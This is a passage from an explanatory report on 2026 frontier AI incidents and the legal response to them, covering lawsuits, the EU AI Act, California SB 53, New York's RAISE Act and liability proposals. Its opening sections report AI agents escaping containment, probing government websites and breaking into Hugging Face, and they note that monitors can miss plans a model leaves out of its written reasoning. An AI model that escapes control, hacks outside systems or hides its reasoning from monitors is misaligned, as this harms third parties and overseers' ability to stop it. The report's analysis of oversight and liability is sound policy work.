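Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's response that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. This was a bold claim, since Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models less than three weeks earlier. Axios also observed that neither company was stopping.

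On 20 September, a research agent gained limited internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site summarising OpenAI's account, reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that the work stopped only after two and a half hours. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch had failed. Detection had improved from days to minutes, but the response still took far longer than the August rules allowed.

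OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites, while OpenAI's incident report linked it to the escape on 20 September. OpenAI itself set the condition for resuming and decided when it had met it. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

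In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a safety review before staff use a model. The review matters because staff can give a model access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but says that some documentation of this kind should be required before any leading model continues reinforcement learning.

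| Measure | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| August pause | Faults that staff could find and fix in two weeks | Models outside the pause, which covered only those intended for release |
| Wider monitoring | An attack that lasts for days, as in July | Plans that a model leaves out of its written reasoning; alerts that staff wrongly dismiss |
| September pause | The gap used on 20 September and others like it | Gaps that nobody has found yet |
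| Training with no internet connection | Accidental connections and many escapes | Damage inside OpenAI's own network |
| Halting a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | A slow or broken shutdown | Delay before anyone gives the order |
| Safety case before training | A run whose safety nobody can explain | A false assumption that its writers and reviewers share |
| Review before staff use | Bad behaviour that appears in tests | Harm during research, before the review |

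The halt system fixes the September failure better than the summer ones. On 27 June, staff had the alert and chose to let the run continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference. The 30-minute rule is more useful here because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. But the rule still depends partly on reading models' written reasoning, which Anthropic and others have found does not always reflect what a model is doing (Fortune, 2026).

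A safety case for the July test would have had to explain why the agents could not get out, which would have been hard to do honestly after 5 July. But OpenAI had believed that the isolation was adequate, and a reviewer inside the company might well have agreed. Outside reviewers can help guard against this. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and called for independent investigation of the worst. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would place assessors inside the company.

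### The November lawsuits

Four days earlier, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies are building systems they do not understand and cannot reliably control. The nonprofits want a court order restraining the companies and do not ask for damages.

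California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack on Hugging Face a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A state attorney general can generally seek civil penalties and an order to change a company's practices.

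Defendants usually have several weeks to respond, so neither suit required an answer by 5 December 2026. OpenAI's answer may resemble its published accounts. It wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, and in its technical report it blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, a persistent model and messages between agents.

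All three had already occurred in OpenAI's training runs in May, so it is hard to call the combination unexpected in July. The test was meant to measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect that its agents might find some in the systems around them, even if it could not have foreseen the particular flaws they used because nobody knew about them.

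OpenAI cannot use several of the defences against claims over the break-in that it has when families sue over chatbots. No customer misused the product, and no one broke its terms of use. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, so no person's free choice came between the company's conduct and the damage. Causation should also be easier to prove, since the agents left detailed records of what they did.

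Product liability and negligence fit less well. Product liability usually applies to products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI never sold the research model. Negligence covers careless development and testing, but it compensates financial loss less readily than injury, and much of Hugging Face's loss was probably the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. A state suing over unsafe practices may be able to avoid that problem, much as the states suing over ChatGPT's safety claims don't have to prove what caused an individual death.

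The nonprofits rely mainly on the companies' own warnings to argue that the harm was foreseeable. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the insurance industry to cover. These warnings make it awkward for the companies to dismiss the danger, but they are too general to show what precaution OpenAI should have taken on 7 July. The alerts of May, June and July are much better evidence of fault, though only against OpenAI.

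The complaint against the five companies opens with the Hugging Face attack and four other incidents: an attempt to hack a university's digital library, access to an Australian government health database, the false tip in Philadelphia and access to vote data in Georgia. Those four all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so a judge may want separate evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

The nonprofits also must show that they are entitled to sue. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. The nonprofits may qualify if they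 diverted staff to deal with these incidents, but probably not if they spent money only on the lawsuit.

Because the nonprofits want an order about future conduct, their case depends mainly on whether such incidents are likely to happen again. OpenAI can point to its pauses, monitoring and outside assessors as evidence that it has dealt with the problem. The nonprofits can reply that an agent escaped again on 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards. Even if the nonprofits win, a judge would have to write an order precise enough to enforce. An order requiring live monitoring of every test that uses tools would be fairly easy to check, but an order to develop AI safely would leave the companies to decide what it meant.

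## Laws that set developers' duties and liability

Some laws require a developer to take certain steps before it releases a model, whether or not the model hurts anyone. Others apply only after someone is hurt and determine who pays. The European Union has both kinds for AI. California regulates developers before release, and New York will from 1 January 2027, but injured Americans still depend mostly on general negligence and product liability law.

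A rule that applies before release can address harms too large for any company to pay for or too widely spread for anyone to sue over. But officials have to know in advance what to require, and a company gains little by doing more than that. The expected penalty also has to exceed what a company would gain by breaking the rule. In an invented example, a required test would delay a launch and cost $30 million in sales, while skipping it carries a 50% chance of being caught and fined $1 million. The expected fine is $500,000, so a company that cares only about money will skip the test.

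Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which knows its model better than any official. If the company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. That incentive is much weaker if victims can't prove what caused their injuries, or if the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers that offer such a model in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free, open-weight models don't have to document the model or give information to those companies, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

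The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of launch, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI,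 Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Under the EU AI Act, developers can launch a model without the European Commission's permission. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require changes, as Gao (2026) explains in *EU AI regulation enters the stage of "substantive enforcement"*. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can therefore stop a release, but it cannot recall weights that have already been published.

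The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, whether any affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging the EU to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, which the EU has limited means to check. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

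The EU AI Act is weakest on models that a company uses only internally. It generally applies when a developer puts a model on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before then. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

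### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, apply safeguards, use outside testers and manage risks from internal use. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new or substantially changed model.

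The law concerns only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Suicides after separate conversations are separate incidents, so they would not meet this definition however many there were. Another 2025 California law, SB 243, covers some of those cases. It requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

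SB 53 also lets each company write the framework it must follow. A developer can weaken its framework, the way Anthropic loosened its scaling policy in February 2026, if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Breaking a framework can lead to a fine, and specific promises are easier to enforce, so companies have a reason to keep their promises vague. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

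New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amendment removed the original bill's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is a condition on release, but a company meets it by naming its owners, giving contact details and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

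| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
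| What the public sees | Summary of training data | Safety framework and a risk summary for each model | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Internal use | Mostly outside the Act if the model never reaches the EU market | Covered, with confidential risk summaries every three months | As in California |
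| Open weights | Covered, with lighter duties below 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Can it stop an unsafe release? | Yes | No | No |

The fines differ greatly. A company with revenue of $20 billion risks a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, while California's maximum for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to it. New York is preparing to enforce its law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its portal on 10 November and that an Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. A week after the portal opened, New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI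 Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Thresholds based on computing power are easy to check, but they reflect a model's training cost more than its danger. As training methods improve, a developer may build an equally dangerous model with less computing power and fall outside the law. To address this, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

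### What SB 53 left out

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, was stricter than SB 53. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower" and its approach as "very light-touch".

SB 53's narrow scope mattered in July 2026, when the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The attack fell outside the law's wording because nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The investigators found that the agents had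 rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called the narrower law a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

SB 53 leaves other state law in place, and California relied on this when it sued OpenAI in November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of misleading the public. The state calls OpenAI a public nuisance in the suit, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as the right to clean water. If the state proves one, a court can order the defendant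 to end it, and the state does not have to show $1 billion in damage.

### Federal bills

Congress could override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

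Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among its sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its audit provisions would go further than SB 53, which only requires a company to explain how it uses outside testers.

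In September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). For people who want strict rules, giving up SB 53 in exchange for a real power to stop releases could be a good trade, but not if the final bill kept the override and dropped that power. The scope of the override also matters, because one that covered ordinary lawsuits could remove victims' existing rights along with the state safety laws.

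None of these bills had become law by 5 December 2026. Bills that Congress doesn't pass expire in early January, when the new Congress begins. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. A weak federal law that overrides the state laws therefore looks less likely now.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

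From 9 December 2026, Directive 2024/2853 will give people in the EU a new way to claim compensation for injuries caused by software. It replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers only products that companies put on the market from that date, so a chatbot launched in November 2026 will stay under the old rules, although a substantial update may count as a new product. Each member state must change its national law by the same date to put the directive into effect.

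An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and how it might change by learning after its release. Releasing a better version later does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

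**Disclosure of evidence.** A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs routinely get such documents, but this would be a considerable change in many European countries.

The court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence it was told to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It also presumes causation if a defect is established and typically causes that kind of injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, so a claimant may still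 lose if the company's records suggest that most similar users would have come to harm anyway.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. This rule would have been relevant to a case like the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, had the directive applied then.

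The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may restrict this defence. A company cannot rely on its own ignorance of that knowledge. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the sycophancy in its 2025 update was undiscoverable. If a company still controls its software after launch, what researchers learn in that period also counts.

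Only individuals can claim compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data that people don't use for work. Hugging Face could not have claimed because it is a company, and a graduate who failed to find a job could not have claimed because the directive doesn't cover that kind of loss. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a model is therefore exempt, but a court may have to decide whether a large company that gives away weights to strengthen its business is acting commercially.

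The directive also does not treat information as a product, so a developer might argue that a bad answer is only information, like an error in an e-book. The claimant would reply that the chatbot is software and that its safeguards failed. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people who sue over carelessness with AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

### One release under both sets of rules

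Suppose that a Californian company with annual revenue of $4 billion trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and signs the EU's Code. Its staff start using the model in January 2027. In February, agents in a hacking test break into a German firm's computers and do $5 million of damage. In April the company launches the model as a chatbot in both places and publishes the weights. In June an update makes the chatbot endorse users' delusions, and two people, one in Lyon and one in Fresno, spend weeks in hospital with psychosis. (All of this is invented.)

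| Event | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the model | Company has notified the Commission, because it plans to sell the model in the EU | Confidential summary of the risks every three months |
| Agents break into the German firm | Duty to report is doubtful, as the model is not yet on the market; the Commission can ask questions | No duty to report, as the damage is 0.5% of the $1 billion threshold |
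| Launch | Report to the AI Office, which can evaluate the model and have it withdrawn; fines up to $120 million | Public risk summary; fines up to $1 million per violation; no power to stop the launch |
| Update harms two users | Probably a serious incident that the company must report | Not a critical safety incident under SB 53 |
| Injured users sue | Claim under the directive, without proof of carelessness | Claim under general state law |

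California learns more than the EU about the model while only staff are using it, but the EU has much stronger powers after the launch. Neither set of safety rules clearly requires the company to report the break-in, the event most like the one that alarmed both governments in 2026.

The user in Lyon can ask a French court for the tests the company ran on its June update, and the company can't defend itself by proving that the April version was safe. The user in Fresno has to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product or prove negligence, and can't sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can enforce it. But the user in Fresno might receive more money, since American juries can award large sums for suffering and sometimes add punitive damages, which the directive does not provide.

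### American proposals on liability

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to define AI systems as products. The bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty. A developer could not use its terms of service to waive users' rights. A company that deployed someone else's model could be liable if it substantially changed the model or deliberately misused it. States could keep stronger protections.

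This bill would put the user in Fresno in a position closer to that of the user in Lyon, although it lacks the directive's full set of presumptions. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models, if the developers publish information about how the models work.

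California made a smaller change with AB 316, in force since January 2026. A developer sued over harm from its AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would go much further than these bills. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat building and releasing the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. A company that blasts pays for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. This kind of liability is also stricter than the European directive because it doesn't require a defect.

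Weil objects to negligence mainly because courts look for a specific precaution the defendant failed to take. They rarely ask whether the developer should have built the model at all, or spent more on safety research. If nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably safe, a developer can take all the known precautions, cause great harm and owe nothing. Under strict liability it would have to pay for that harm, so it would have to weigh the risk before going ahead. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence encourages people to drive carefully, while strict liability also makes them consider whether to drive.

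Strict liability may also weaken a company's incentive to avoid tests whose results could become evidence of negligence, because the company must pay regardless of what it knew.

American courts usually apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities only when an activity remains highly dangerous despite reasonable care and is not in common use. More than a billion people use chatbots, which counts against applying the doctrine to AI. Weil can reply that very few companies train frontier models, just as few companies do blasting even though many people live in the buildings constructed afterward. A court could accept this argument for a model that can hack hospitals but reject it for one that helps with homework, so legislation would be a more reliable way to impose strict liability.

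Even strict liability deters too little when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and it has little reason to prevent the other $990 million.

Weil proposes making companies pay for such risks in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose, again with invented figures, one in ten releases of this kind causes a related but limited accident, such as an escaped agent that does $20 million of damage. If the court added $9.9 billion in punitive damages each time, the expected cost of each release would rise by the missing $990 million. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement.

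### Objections and replies

Constitutional law is a serious obstacle to punitive damages on this scale. In the example they are 495 times the actual loss, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Courts may consider harm that could have happened but did not. However, the Court ruled in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and that group includes nearly everyone at risk from a global disaster. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never occurred, and a tenfold error would change the award by billions of dollars.

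Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because developers don't capture all the benefits of a release. For example, a release might bring the public $500 million in benefits, of which the company earns $100 million, and cause $150 million in harm despite reasonable care. Society would gain $350 million overall. Under strict liability the company would lose $50 million, so it would cancel the release. Under negligence it would go ahead, and the injured people would bear their own losses.

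A defender of strict liability can answer that subsidies such as research grants and tax credits are a better way to reward useful inventions than making victims bear uncompensated losses for everyone else's benefit. This is a strong argument about fairness, but it depends on governments providing the subsidies. If they don't, strict liability could prevent some releases that would do more good than harm.

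Strict liability would be hardest on small and open developers. A large company can spread its losses over many customers, while a developer that gives away its weights earns nothing from each use and can't stop a criminal from using them. Making it pay for every misuse could end open releases by all but wealthy developers. One reply is that victims suffer the same harm whether or not the model was free. A more practical answer is to apply strict liability only above a set level of dangerous ability, which would spare most small models. This rule would still discourage a well-funded company from publishing the weights of a very dangerous model, which is arguably its purpose.

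### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. Insurers that might have to pay claims would have a reason to inspect the model and could charge careless developers more. A developer would be unable to release a model without insurance, so insurers would in effect act as regulators.

Insurers may not want to cover AI developers' liability. They set prices from past losses and spread risk across customers, and neither method works well for a new model, which has little loss history and whose flaws could affect many customers at once because every copy shares them. In 2025 several American insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies. California also forbids insurers to cover punitive damages, so lawmakers would have to change that rule before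 insurance could support Weil's full proposal, which includes such damages.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear reactor operators must buy as much private insurance as is available and promise to contribute to a shared fund after an accident at any plant. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at about that amount. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a similar scheme for developers of frontier AI models, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance.

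A shared fund would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. A cap makes the risk insurable but leaves a company with no further financial reason to prevent losses above the cap, which Weil's punitive damages were designed to cover. Insurance could therefore work well for accidents that cause losses in the millions or low billions, but a government would still need the power to stop a release that risks larger losses.
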